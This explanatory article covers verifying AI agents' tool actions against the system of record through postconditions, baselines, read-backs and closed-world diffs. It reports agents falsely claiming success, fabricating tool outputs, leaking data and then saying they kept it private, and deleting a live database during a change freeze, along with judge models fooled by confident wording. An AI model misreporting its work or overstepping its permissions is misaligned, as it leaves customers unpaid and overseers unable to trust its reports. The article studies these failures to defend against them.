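# Verifying an AI agent's actions against the system of record

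## Actions, side effects and the system of record

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other software by calling tools, usually over many steps. Companies use agents to issue refunds, edit customer records and send messages. When an agent finishes, it reports what it did, and that report can be wrong. Verifying an action against the system of record means checking the data stored in the system that officially holds the result, instead of relying on the agent's report. For a refund, that system is usually the payment provider's. Someone writes down beforehand what the data must look like after the action, and a program checks whether the stored data match that description.

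### How an agent acts

A language model only produces output and cannot access a payment system or a mailbox by itself. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own." To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of some operations, such as "create refund", with the inputs that each one takes. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request for one operation with its arguments filled in. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the operation and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

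The same page describes the cycle as a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation and the list of tools. If the model replies with tool calls, the harness executes them, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, reaches its output limit or refuses to continue, so the end of a run doesn't by itself show that the work is complete.

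To issue a refund, the model sends a request to the harness, which forwards it over a network to the payment provider. The provider changes its own data and returns a response. The harness passes the response to the model, which then writes to the customer. A fault at any of these steps can leave the customer with a message that doesn't match what happened to their money.

A *side effect* is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or an altered record. Programmers normally use the term for something incidental, as when a function that should only compute a value also modifies a file. But a refund agent is run in order to produce a side effect, the payment to the customer.

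### Effect, response and report

The *effect* of a tool call is the change in the service's data. The *response* is what the service sent back to the harness. The *agent's report* is the agent's account of what it did, in its final message or in a status field. A customer sees the report, and a developer who opens the logs also sees the response, but neither has yet looked at the effect.

Existing accounts tend to draw only one of these distinctions. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe a tool call by the action *a*, the response *r*, and the state of the world before and after the call, *S* and *S′*. They call a tool atomic if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*. They argue that agent frameworks mostly assume tools are atomic, but that real services often aren't. They leave out the agent's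 report because their subject is the tool. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The transcript includes both the services' responses and the agent's messages.

Separating all three is useful because the repairs differ. A wrong or incomplete response is a problem with the service or the network, which a better model won't fix. If the response was accurate but the agent's report contradicts it, the problem is with the agent.

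When an operation has several parts, the response may not match the effect. Mansoor and colleagues describe a service that applies some of the changes, fails on the rest, and still returns HTTP 200, the web's ordinary success code. A response can also be accurate without confirming that the operation is complete. RFC 9110, the specification of HTTP, defines the code 202 Accepted for a request that a server has accepted but not finished processing. The server may later decline to act on the request, and HTTP has no way to send a corrected code afterwards. An agent that receives a 202 for a refund therefore can't assume the refund was made. Sometimes no response arrives, which raises the separate problem of when to retry.

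An agent can misreport the response it gets from a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a failed operation returns a field named isError set to true. This field does not stop a model from reading the error and then telling the customer that the money is on its way. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page describes a reported case from July 2025 involving Google's command-line coding assistant. Product manager Anuraag Gupta said that the assistant misinterpreted a failed command to create a directory. It allegedly carried on as if the directory existed, and the file moves that followed overwrote all but one of his files.

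An agent's report can also disagree with the actual effect when no tool has returned a response. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Salesforce engineer Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of an agent that writes "I have processed your refund" without calling the refund tool. The customer leaves satisfied, but the invoice is still open in the billing system. Banerjee explains that, with identical code and prompts, an agent may emit the tool call in one run and only narrate it in another. False reports also occur in practice. In the failed runs that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined, agents that recorded a status had recorded success about three times in four.

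### Postconditions

Checking an effect requires a statement of what the effect should have been. A *postcondition* is a statement, testable as true or false, of what must hold after an action. The idea comes from the theory of programming, and in particular from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In the notation that is now usual, a Hoare triple looks like this:

{P} C {Q}

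If the precondition P is true before the command C starts, then the postcondition Q is true when C finishes. For example, {x = 5} x := x + 1 {x = 6} is a true triple.

Hoare's own worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r, with all numbers whole and non-negative. Its postcondition has two clauses:

x = r + y × q, and r < y

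Both clauses are needed. The program begins by setting r to x and q to 0, which makes the first clause true before any division has taken place. A check that used only the first clause would pass a program that never divided. A loose condition for a refund can likewise pass when no refund has been made.

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, turned the triple into a working method for software. Meyer compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must deliver it within four hours. In Eiffel, the language Meyer designed around this idea, a routine's precondition follows the word "require" and its postcondition follows "ensure". If the precondition fails, the bug is in the calling code. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is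 in the routine.

An Eiffel postcondition can compare a value with what it was before the routine ran, and checking an agent's action can require the same comparison. A routine that adds a child to a node in a tree has the postcondition child_count = old child_count + 1, where "old" means the value on entry. Without the old value, the program could not distinguish a correct addition from a tree that already had the right number of children. Similarly, the correct total after a refund depends on how much the company had refunded before.

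A postcondition can be proved or observed. *StateMirror* (2026), a paper on faulty tool calls by coding agents, notes that the same conditions underlie tools that analyse a program's text, such as Dafny, and tools that monitor a program as it runs. Hoare was interested in proof. His method uses the program's text and axioms describing the machine to deduce, before running anything, that Q will hold for every input that satisfies P.

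An agent's refund can't be proved correct in advance, because there is no program text from which to deduce that a language model will call the right tool with the right amount, and the company using the agent normally has no access to the payment provider's code either. The company can only check the result with a *read-back*, a read-only query sent after the action to see whether the postcondition Q holds.

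A read-back gives a much weaker guarantee than a Hoare triple, because it covers a single run and comes after the money has moved. It also can't establish that the agent caused the change, since a colleague may have issued the same refund by hand a minute earlier. But it doesn't depend on the model's reliability, and it is still useful where a triple guarantees nothing. Hoare's triples guarantee a result only "provided that the program successfully terminates". With y = 0, the division program above subtracts zero for ever, and its triple is still formally true. A read-back doesn't assume that the agent terminates successfully, so the harness can send one after a crash as well as after a clean finish. In the Gemini CLI case, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that Gupta blamed the lack of a "read after write" step, in which the agent lists the directory straight after the command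 that should have created it.

A check called a postcondition doesn't always test whether the action took effect. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare-style contract. The harness calls a tool only if its precondition holds in a store of trusted facts, and adds the result to the store only if the postcondition holds. This keeps malformed and out-of-range results from spreading through the agent's later steps. However, the postcondition tests only the store and the result the tool returned, not the service's own data, so a well-formed response about a refund that never happened could pass. Verification against a system of record needs a postcondition like that of Mansoor and colleagues, who define success on *S′*, the actual state of the world after the action.

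### The system of record

The *system of record*, or authoritative system, is the system whose stored data settles whether an effect happened. If another system disagrees with it, the value in the system of record is by definition the correct one (Martin Kleppmann, *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, 2017). Caches, replicas and dashboards can all be out of date while working as designed. A cache keeps copies for fast reading, a replica is a second copy of a database that may lag behind the original, and a dashboard often draws on a data warehouse that other systems feed. Search indexes are also copies (Kleppmann, *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, 2015).

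Somebody has to decide which system is the system of record. Dartmouth College's data-governance page *Source Systems* refers to systems "organizationally determined" to be the source for particular data. The software doesn't determine this, because the same database product can be the system of record in one application and a store of copies in another.

Which system is the system of record depends on the fact being checked. A support desk's database is the system of record for whether a ticket is open. If the agent adds a note to the ticket reading "refunded $120", the database is authoritative evidence that the agent wrote the note, but the note is only the agent's report that the refund happened.

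### A partial refund

In a hypothetical case, a customer paid $300, and the payment provider lists the payment as charge ch_81 with nothing refunded. The customer has complained, and support ticket T-52 is open. The agent's task is to refund $120, email the customer once about the refund, and close the ticket.

| Fact | Before | After | System of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total refunded on ch_81 | $0 | $120 | Payment provider |
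| Emails to the customer about this refund | 0 | 1 | Email service |
| Status of T-52 | Open | Closed | Support desk |

In the triple, P is the "before" column, C is the agent's tool calls, and the "after" column is a first draft of Q. The draft is too loose because it would allow, for example, a second refund on another of the same customer's charges, which a full condition has to exclude.

Suppose the agent ends with "I've refunded $120, emailed the customer and closed the ticket." Each of the three effects either happened or didn't, so there are eight possible end states, and the agent could write that sentence in any of them. Duplicate emails and wrong refund amounts add more end states.

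The refund must be checked before the email is sent, because the email passes the agent's claim about the refund on to the customer and cannot be recalled. The procedure below runs once for each of the three actions.

1. Write the postcondition before the action runs, including what must stay unchanged.
2. Name the system of record for each fact in it, and decide which program will query that system.
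3. Save the baseline, meaning the relevant records as they stand just before the action.
4. Run the action. Where the service supports it, attach an idempotency key, an identifier that makes the service carry out a repeated request at most once.
5. Send the read-back, and compare the answer with the postcondition and the baseline.
6. Record a verdict: met, not met or undetermined.
7. If the verdict is met, go on to the next action. If it is undetermined, query again or pass the case to a person. If it is not met, repair the damage, or retry once it is clear that the first request can no longer take effect.

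## Why the agent's report is weak evidence

Checking the system of record takes an extra query and sometimes a wait. A company could skip both if the agent's reports were reliable enough, or if a reviewer could pick out the false ones by reading the run's log. Benchmark results for customer-service agents give a rough idea of how reliable the reports are and how well reviewers can spot false ones.

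### How often a claim of success is false

A *false success* is a run in which the agent reports completion but the system of record shows otherwise. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado counted false successes on tau2-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent works for a simulated airline, retailer or telecom company, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end of the run, a program passes or fails the agent by comparing the final data with the state that the task required, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

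Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents passed 8,146 and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. This gave 616 false successes, whose messages contained only claims, and 753 honest failures, whose messages contained only admissions. Advani labelled the other 361 ambiguous because their messages contained both or neither.

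The method matches wording and doesn't check each claim. A run fails if any part of the final data is wrong, so an agent that made the right refund but also cancelled the wrong order could count as a false success, even if its closing message mentioned only the refund. Conversely, an agent that invented a refund and added "I am sorry for the trouble" would be placed in the ambiguous group. These errors seem fairly rare, since human readers who saw the full runs confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels and 91 of 100 honest-failure labels.

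So 36% of the failures were false successes. But a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" doesn't know whether the run failed. The more useful number for the customer is the share of claimed successes that are false:

616 / (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7%

This assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success. If some didn't, there were fewer true claims and the false share is higher. Also counting all 361 ambiguous messages as false claims would raise the false share to about 11%.

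The average also hides a large difference between domains. The last column below applies the same calculation to each one.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False share of claimed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 7% |

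For an agent that issues refunds, the airline and retail rows are a better guide than the average. The average is lower because more than 40% of the runs came from telecom, where false successes almost never occurred.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer acts as a second observer. In the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the data, but in telecom the customer can also act on the system and see whether a claimed fix has worked. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain in the benchmark where the customer has this access, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from those in the other domains. Honest failures made up 79% of the telecom failures, so the tasks there may simply lead agents to give up or hand over to a person more often. Isolating the observer's effect would require running the same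 tasks with and without the customer's access.

### What a claim is worth as evidence

The same counts show how much a claim of success should change a reader's mind. Across all runs, the odds of success were 8,146 to 1,730, or about 4.7 to 1. Among runs that claimed success, the odds were 8,146 to 616, or about 13 to 1, which is 2.8 times as high.

If every successful run ends with a claim of success, this multiplier is 1 divided by the share of failed runs that also end with one. An agent that claimed success after every failure would have a multiplier of 1, and a reader would learn nothing from its reports.

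The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. Advani found that it was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a multiplier of nearly 8, and 79% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a multiplier of about 1.3. It was 30–35% for the two Claude models and roughly 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. The Qwen model had the highest share of these even though it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the runs that Advani inspected, that reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

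Older agents did worse in Advani's analysis of published runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The agents wrote a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, so there were no phrases to interpret. Two of the four agent designs had 1,879 failed runs with a usable status, and the agents had written "success" in 1,425 of them. Advani left out the other two designs because they had written "success" in all 2,602 of the runs they finished, whatever the result, so their status field had a multiplier of exactly 1. A developer who inherits a status field could check whether it has ever contained "fail", because if it hasn't, it is useless as evidence.

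In AppWorld's false successes, the agent typically read data many times, for instance by repeatedly listing payment transactions, and then declared the task complete without having changed anything. False claims made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, at 88%, compared with 70% on the hardest.

### Why reading the transcript doesn't repair this

Since the transcript also contains the services' responses, a careful reader should catch some false claims. Companies with thousands of runs often use another language model, called a judge, to read the transcripts. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict, and Advani converted these into a suspicion score.

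The usual measure for such scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly gives 1.

The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani hid the agent's closing message from it. The two judges built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, peaked at 0.57 and 0.55. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, which the agent never saw. The best of them scored 0.63.

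Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Advani compared runs where the agent falsely claimed success with runs where it admitted failure, and the judges found the honest runs more suspicious in at least 70% of pairs. Both kinds of run had failed, so the judges were largely repeating what the agent had said about itself.

All five judges are now old models, and a current one might do better. Some evidence suggests that better questions also help. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore, in which the judge answered narrow yes-or-no questions written for each task. In one run, the agent had to email a new employee a welcome message with the staff handbook attached. The message said the handbook was attached, but the tool call that sent it included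 no file, and the judge marked the step as not done. Baek and colleagues found that the judge generally caught false claims of this kind, though they give no rate. The improvement could come from the narrower questions or from a stronger model, and the tests don't separate the two.

Even a perfect reader can learn only what the log contains. If the payment provider returned "succeeded" for a refund it never made, the log looks the same as it would if the refund had been made.

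### A classifier that flags suspicious runs

Advani got better results from a much simpler program. It counts words and pairs of words in a run's text and uses a set of decision trees to estimate whether the run is a false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs for review, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. The best judge found 13% when flagging the same share of runs. When the classifier flagged 20% of runs, it found 89% of the false successes, but about seven in ten flags were false alarms.

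Suppose a company receives 1,000 claims of success, of which 70 are false. Staff review the 100 most suspicious and find about 50 of the false ones. About 20 false claims remain among the 900 that nobody reviewed, or roughly 2%, compared with 7% of the original 1,000. This improvement requires 100 reviews, and each reviewer still has to look up what happened to the refund.

Advani used wording to define a false success, so a classifier that uses wording could be relearning the definition, but two tests suggest it isn't. Removing the 30 most informative words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a version without the closing message did nearly as well as one given only that message.

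A bigger obstacle in practice is that the classifier works less well in a new domain. Its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. A simpler linear version recovered to around 0.8 once Advani added 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. To label those examples, a company has to know which of its own claimed successes were false, which it can only learn from the system of record. Advani recommends using the classifier to decide which runs to review first, and checking the data directly where the stakes are high.

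### False reports in particular cases

An agent may act on its own false report, and benchmark totals don't show the consequences. In another test that Baek and colleagues describe, an agent had to book flights through a website and add them to the user's calendar. It clicked the "Pay" button, and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a "Payment has been completed" message. No tool output contained that message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, skipped the snapshot again, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two entries in a real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

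The two calendar entries only repeated the agent's own claim, as a "refunded $120" note on a support ticket would. Anyone who doubted the agent's message and checked the calendar could have mistaken the entries for confirmation.

A check that goes through the agent's own tools can also miss a false report. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing a group of agents that had email accounts and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually reset its local mail software and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner logged in to the mail provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had only cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, so a search through Ash's mail software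 could not have found the message.

Other reports in the same study were accurate in a narrow sense. A second researcher objected that Ash had named people in a public post, and demanded that it delete what it had stored about them. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said "the record is gone", but the conversation containing the names was still part of its input. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to watch a file for changes. Ash started two background scripts and announced "Setup Complete!" The setup was complete, but the announcement didn't mention that neither script had a stopping condition. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single clear failures, often by provoking them, so their cases don't show how often such failures happen.

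In the Gemini CLI incident of July 2025, the agent checked the original folder after trying to move files to a folder it had failed to create. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) relays Gupta's explanation that when the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, citing Gupta's post, which has since disappeared, adds that the agent then listed the original folder, saw that it was empty and declared this stage finished. A successful move would also have emptied that folder, so this check could not expose the problem, but listing the destination would have.

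In the same month, an agent was wrong in the opposite direction. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database was part of entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's project and held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost. Replit later told IT Brew (2026) that the agent had hallucinated the answer, and that the company had since made the agent search Replit's documentation.

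In a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin also says the agent falsely claimed that software tests had passed, and that this came to light only when a later batch job failed. Masad confirmed only the deletion, so the account of the tests rests on Lemkin's posts alone.

### Four causes

A false report of a refund can come about in at least four ways, and they leave different traces in the log.

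| Cause | What the log contains | Can a reader of the log find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the result | A refund call and an error from the provider | Yes |
| The agent skipped the step | No refund call | Yes |
| The provider wrongly returned success | A refund call and a success response | No |
| The agent knowingly misstated the result | An error or a missing call, and earlier text in which the agent acknowledges it | Only if the agent wrote the acknowledgement down |

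In the failed folder case, Gemini CLI misread a result. In the cases of the missing handbook and the skipped snapshots, the agent never took the step at all. The remedy for both kinds of failure is a better model or a stricter harness, such as one that blocks further steps after an error until the agent has dealt with it.

When a service wrongly returns success, as with the partly completed operations that Mansoor and colleagues describe, the agent accurately repeats a false result. Benchmark figures probably understate how often this causes false reports. The tools in tau2-bench directly change the data in a simulation, so there is little chance of a false success. An agent that uses real payment and email services is exposed to their faults as well as its own.

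It is hardest to establish that an agent knowingly misstated what it did. An outsider can at best find earlier output that contradicts the report. In the handbook case, Baek and colleagues quote their judge's observation that, two steps before sending the email, the agent had noted in its reasoning that it would not be able to attach the file. A customer-service agent in the same tests noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, then listed them in a message to the customer and recorded afterwards that it had kept them private. Neither case proves intent to deceive, since a model can also lose track of what it wrote earlier. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because its answer is one more report from the same source. According to Fortune, for example, Replit's agent said that it had panicked.

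Instructions can also lead an agent to make false statements. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tested behaviour, that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". In some situations, it more often complies when a developer instructs it to assert things it knows to be false. A company that tells its agent always to reassure customers about their refunds could unintentionally cause false reports.

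A read-back works the same way whichever of these causes applies, so nobody has to diagnose the agent before finding out that the customer hasn't been paid.

### The case for trusting reports

A fair objection is that the figures above make agents look quite trustworthy. About 93% of claimed successes on tau2-bench were true, and the newest models in that sample were about a year old by the end of 2026.

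Developers describe uneven progress. *Section 4a*, an outside digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims by the model about its own actions. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card for the later Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic documents recurring failures from 886 sessions of internal use. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The card for Mythos 5.1 then reported the decline in honesty under pressure. These descriptions of behaviour don't include a rate of false completion claims that a company could use in place of the 7%.

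Suppose the optimists are right, and an agent fails in only 5% of runs and claims success in 13% of those failures, the lowest share Advani found. Then about 0.7% of its claimed successes are false, or roughly 1 in 150. A company may well accept that error rate for support ticket labels. But if the agent reports 10,000 refunds a month, around 70 customers will get a message about a refund that isn't coming.

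Much of the accuracy of an agent's reports also comes from its skill at the task rather than its honesty about failures. On tau2-bench, an agent that always declared success would have been right in 82% of runs, because agents succeeded that often. As agents fail less, more of their claims are true, even if they are no better at reporting their failures. The company then has fewer false reports to find, but a customer who reads one has no better way to recognise it.

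A better model also doesn't help much when the service's response is wrong or never arrives. If a request for a $120 refund times out and the agent sends it again, both requests may go through. The agent may then report "I've refunded $120" when the customer has received $240.

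## Writing the postcondition before the action runs

After that double payment, a program that searches for a $120 refund on ch_81 finds one and passes the agent. To catch the fault, the program would have to require exactly one refund, or compare the refunded total with the total from before the agent started. The comparison works only if someone saved the earlier total before the agent sent its first request.

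### Reasons for writing it first

A postcondition written after the action tends to fit what happened. If a support manager opens the provider's record and sees a refund of $210, they may well think of an explanation, such as a returned delivery charge. A manager who wrote down $120 beforehand has a discrepancy to investigate. A language model that writes its check after making the call can copy the call's arguments from its input. Gemini CLI likewise chose its uninformative check of the original folder only after moving the files.

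Writing the postcondition first matters because it is the easiest way to keep the condition independent of what the agent did. A condition that an engineer wrote a year ago for every refund is as good as a new one, and so is a condition written the next day by someone who has seen only the customer's request.

The need for a baseline is harder to avoid. Many fields hold only their latest value. Once ticket T-52 is marked "closed", nobody can tell whether it was open when the agent began unless the support desk keeps a history. Some services make the earlier state recoverable. If the provider stores every refund with its creation time, for example, a program can calculate yesterday's total today.

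The query also needs something to search for. If the provider lets callers store their own reference with a refund, the harness can attach a label such as "T-52-refund" to the request. Without one, a program that finds a $120 refund on ch_81 can't tell whether the agent or a colleague made it. The provider's response normally contains an identifier that would serve equally well, but after a timeout there is no response. (An idempotency key has a different job, which is to prevent a second refund.)

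Finally, writing the condition means naming the query that will test it, and sometimes no such query exists. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police didn't know until Anthropic told them in October, and then found the tip in their records. People who submit a public form usually can't search such records. A company that notices beforehand that it can't check the result can withhold the action, use a different service or give the job to a person. If the action is harmless and easy to undo, the company may reasonably go ahead anyway.

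Park (2026) argues in *Agentic Problem Frames* that nobody can fully specify an agent's task when designing the agent, because requests like "prepare for a business trip" are too incomplete. The specification has to be completed just before execution, once someone has added the relevant policies and records. Park supports this with two worked scenarios rather than measurements, but a refund desk would have to work the same way. An engineer can write a template for all refunds, with blanks for the charge, the amount and the label, and a program can fill in the blanks for each case.

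The source of those values matters as much as the timing. If the agent misreads the price list and also fills in the template, it puts the same wrong amount in both the request and the condition, and the check passes. The program should take the $120 from somewhere else, such as the order record or a form that a staff member completed.

### The parts of a condition

An author can write a postcondition as C(S, S′), where S is the baseline and S′ is the same records after the action. A postcondition for an action like a refund needs five parts.

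The *object* is the record the action should change. It is given by an identifier because a description such as "the customer's last payment" may refer to a different charge by the time the check runs. The *values* are what the record's fields should contain afterward, including easily forgotten fields such as the currency.

The *count* is how many matching records there should be. Programmers often test only whether a search returns anything, which amounts to "at least one". For payments and messages, the right count is nearly always "exactly one".

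A *preservation condition* lists what must be the same in S′ as in S. It is the hardest part to write because the list of things an agent should leave alone has no natural end.

Without a *deadline*, the check could never return "not met", because a missing refund might still arrive later. A program can accept the object and the values as soon as it sees the refund, but it can safely accept "exactly one" and "unchanged" only when no earlier request can still take effect. Until then, a delayed duplicate could still arrive.

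The author of a condition also has to decide how far from the agent the outcome lies. Park draws on work by Zave and Jackson (1997), who defined a requirement as a desired change in the world and a specification as what the machine does to bring it about. For a lift, sending the control signal belongs to the specification, and the lift's safe arrival at the right floor is the requirement. They connected the two with a formula:

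S, K ⊢ R

Here S is the specification (not the baseline), K is knowledge about the world, and R is the requirement. The formula means that R follows from S and K together, but not from S alone.

The refund customer wants $120 in their bank account, but the company can't query the customer's bank. It can check no further than the provider's record, so it relies on an assumption in K that a refund the provider lists as complete will reach the bank. It makes sense to write that assumption next to the condition, because if it is false, every check will pass and customers will still be missing their money.

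An agent also can't guarantee what people will do. Park follows Jackson in calling people a *biddable* domain, meaning that a system can prompt them to act but can't make them. "The email service lists exactly one message to this customer about this refund" is therefore a fair postcondition for an agent's work, while "The customer has read the email" is a poor one.

### The refund condition, weak and full

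The weakest postcondition someone might write is "a refund exists". This means only that R(S′), the set of all refunds in the company's account with the provider, is not empty, which has been true since the company issued its first refund.

For the full version, suppose the harness attaches the label "T-52-refund" to every refund request that the agent makes while working on this ticket. Let L be the set of refunds in S′ with that label, and let T(c, S) be the total refunded on charge c in state S. The condition for the refund step is:

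1. Object: every refund in L is on ch_81.
2. Values: every refund in L is for 120 US dollars and is complete.
3. Count: L contains exactly one refund.
4. Total: T(ch_81, S′) − T(ch_81, S) = $120.
5. Preservation: T(c, S′) = T(c, S) for each of this customer's other charges, T-52 is still open, and the email service lists no message about this refund.
6. Deadline: clauses 1 to 5 all hold ten minutes after the request.

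The condition for the email step is that exactly one message went to the right address with the right amount in it. The condition for the last step is that T-52 is closed and clauses 1 to 4 still hold.

| Fault | What the records contain | "A refund exists" | Which of clauses 1 to 5 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong charge | $120 refunded on another of the customer's charges | Passes | Object, total, preservation |
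| Wrong amount | $210 refunded on ch_81 | Passes | Values, total |
| Double refund | Two refunds of $120 on ch_81 | Passes | Count, total |
| Second customer touched | $120 refunded on ch_81 and $120 on a stranger's charge | Passes | Object, count |
| Ticket closed without a refund | T-52 closed, nothing refunded on ch_81 | Passes if the company has ever made a refund | Count, total, preservation |

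When there is no refund, L is empty, and the clauses on object and values are both true because they constrain only refunds that exist. The count is also needed to establish that there is one correct refund.

The total covers refunds without the label, which the other clauses miss. If a colleague refunds $120 by hand while the agent is working, L still contains exactly one refund, but the total on ch_81 has risen by $240. The condition then fails, even though the agent did nothing wrong. It should fail, because the customer has been refunded twice and somebody needs to look into it.

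The label marks only requests that pass through the harness. If an agent could also log in to the provider's website in a browser, it might refund a stranger without leaving a label, and none of these clauses would fail.

### Fixing the outcome and leaving the path open

None of the six clauses specifies how the agent finds the charge or which tools it calls. An agent might search by email address, order number or the ticket's history, and any of these is fine if the right charge ends up with the right refund. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) objects to tests that compare an agent's tool calls with an expected sequence. Such tests fail agents that take an equally good route, and a matching sequence doesn't guarantee that the intended change happened.

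In one of their cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect research files in a "hub" on a replica of the file-storage service Box, using an API that Box had introduced in July 2025. In the run without documentation, the model tried a different feature, got empty responses and claimed to have finished. In the run with documentation, it created the hub, added the files and then listed the hub's contents to check. A postcondition requiring that the hub exist and contain the files would fail the first run and pass the second, without mentioning any of those calls.

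An outcome can also be defined too narrowly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs on τ-bench, the forerunner of the benchmark from which Advani counted false successes. They found that some task definitions left out legitimate alternatives, so an agent could fail the comparison with the expected database after making an acceptable change. Similarly, if the company's policy allows store credit and the customer prefers it, an agent could correctly issue $120 of credit and still fail the refund condition. Whoever writes the condition should decide beforehand which alternatives are acceptable and join them with "or". A person can handle any that nobody foresaw.

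### Comparing everything before and after

A preservation clause covers only the records its author thought of. Agent-Diff instead treats every change as a fault unless part of the condition accounts for it.

The benchmark has 224 tasks on replicas of the office services Box, Slack, Linear and Google Calendar. A program copies every table in the replica before the agent starts and again when it stops. Comparing the copies shows which records were added, deleted or changed. Each assertion in a task specifies a kind of change, a type of record, the values its fields must have, and how many records should match. In one Box task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one, so the task needs one assertion for the deletion and one for the update.

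The rule for everything else is a *closed-world invariant*. Write ΔS for all the differences between the two copies, A for the assertions, and F for a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The run is clean only if

ΔS \ cover(A, F) = ∅

The program removes every difference that an assertion or the ignore list accounts for. If any difference remains, the task scores zero. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated file therefore gets no credit for the eight.

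In this format, the payment part of the refund condition would need two assertions.

| Kind of change | Type of record | Required values | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Refund | Charge ch_81, $120 | 1 |
| Updated | Charge | Identifier ch_81, refunded total $120 | 1 |

A refund to a stranger would fail this test even if nobody had anticipated it, because it would add a record that neither line covers. A changed address or a deleted card would also fail.

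Pysklo and colleagues contrast their method with τ-bench, which they say checks the target state and ignores unrelated changes. Cao and colleagues, however, say τ-bench's database comparison penalises any change at all. Cao's account is probably the better guide to how the benchmark behaves, because it rests on individual runs that the team read by hand.

A company can't use this method unchanged on live systems. Each Agent-Diff run has its own replica, so every difference must come from the agent. On a real payment account, colleagues and other programs may make hundreds of changes in the same ten minutes, and the provider won't let the company copy all its tables. A workable compromise is to apply the closed-world rule to a small region, such as all of this customer's records plus everything that carries the run's label, though this check misses changes outside that region.

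### Changes that the system makes by itself

A closed-world rule also assumes that someone can list the legitimate changes. This is often difficult with business software because companies program it to react to events. A new record may trigger a rule that changes a second record, which may trigger another rule. The tool's response usually includes only the first change.

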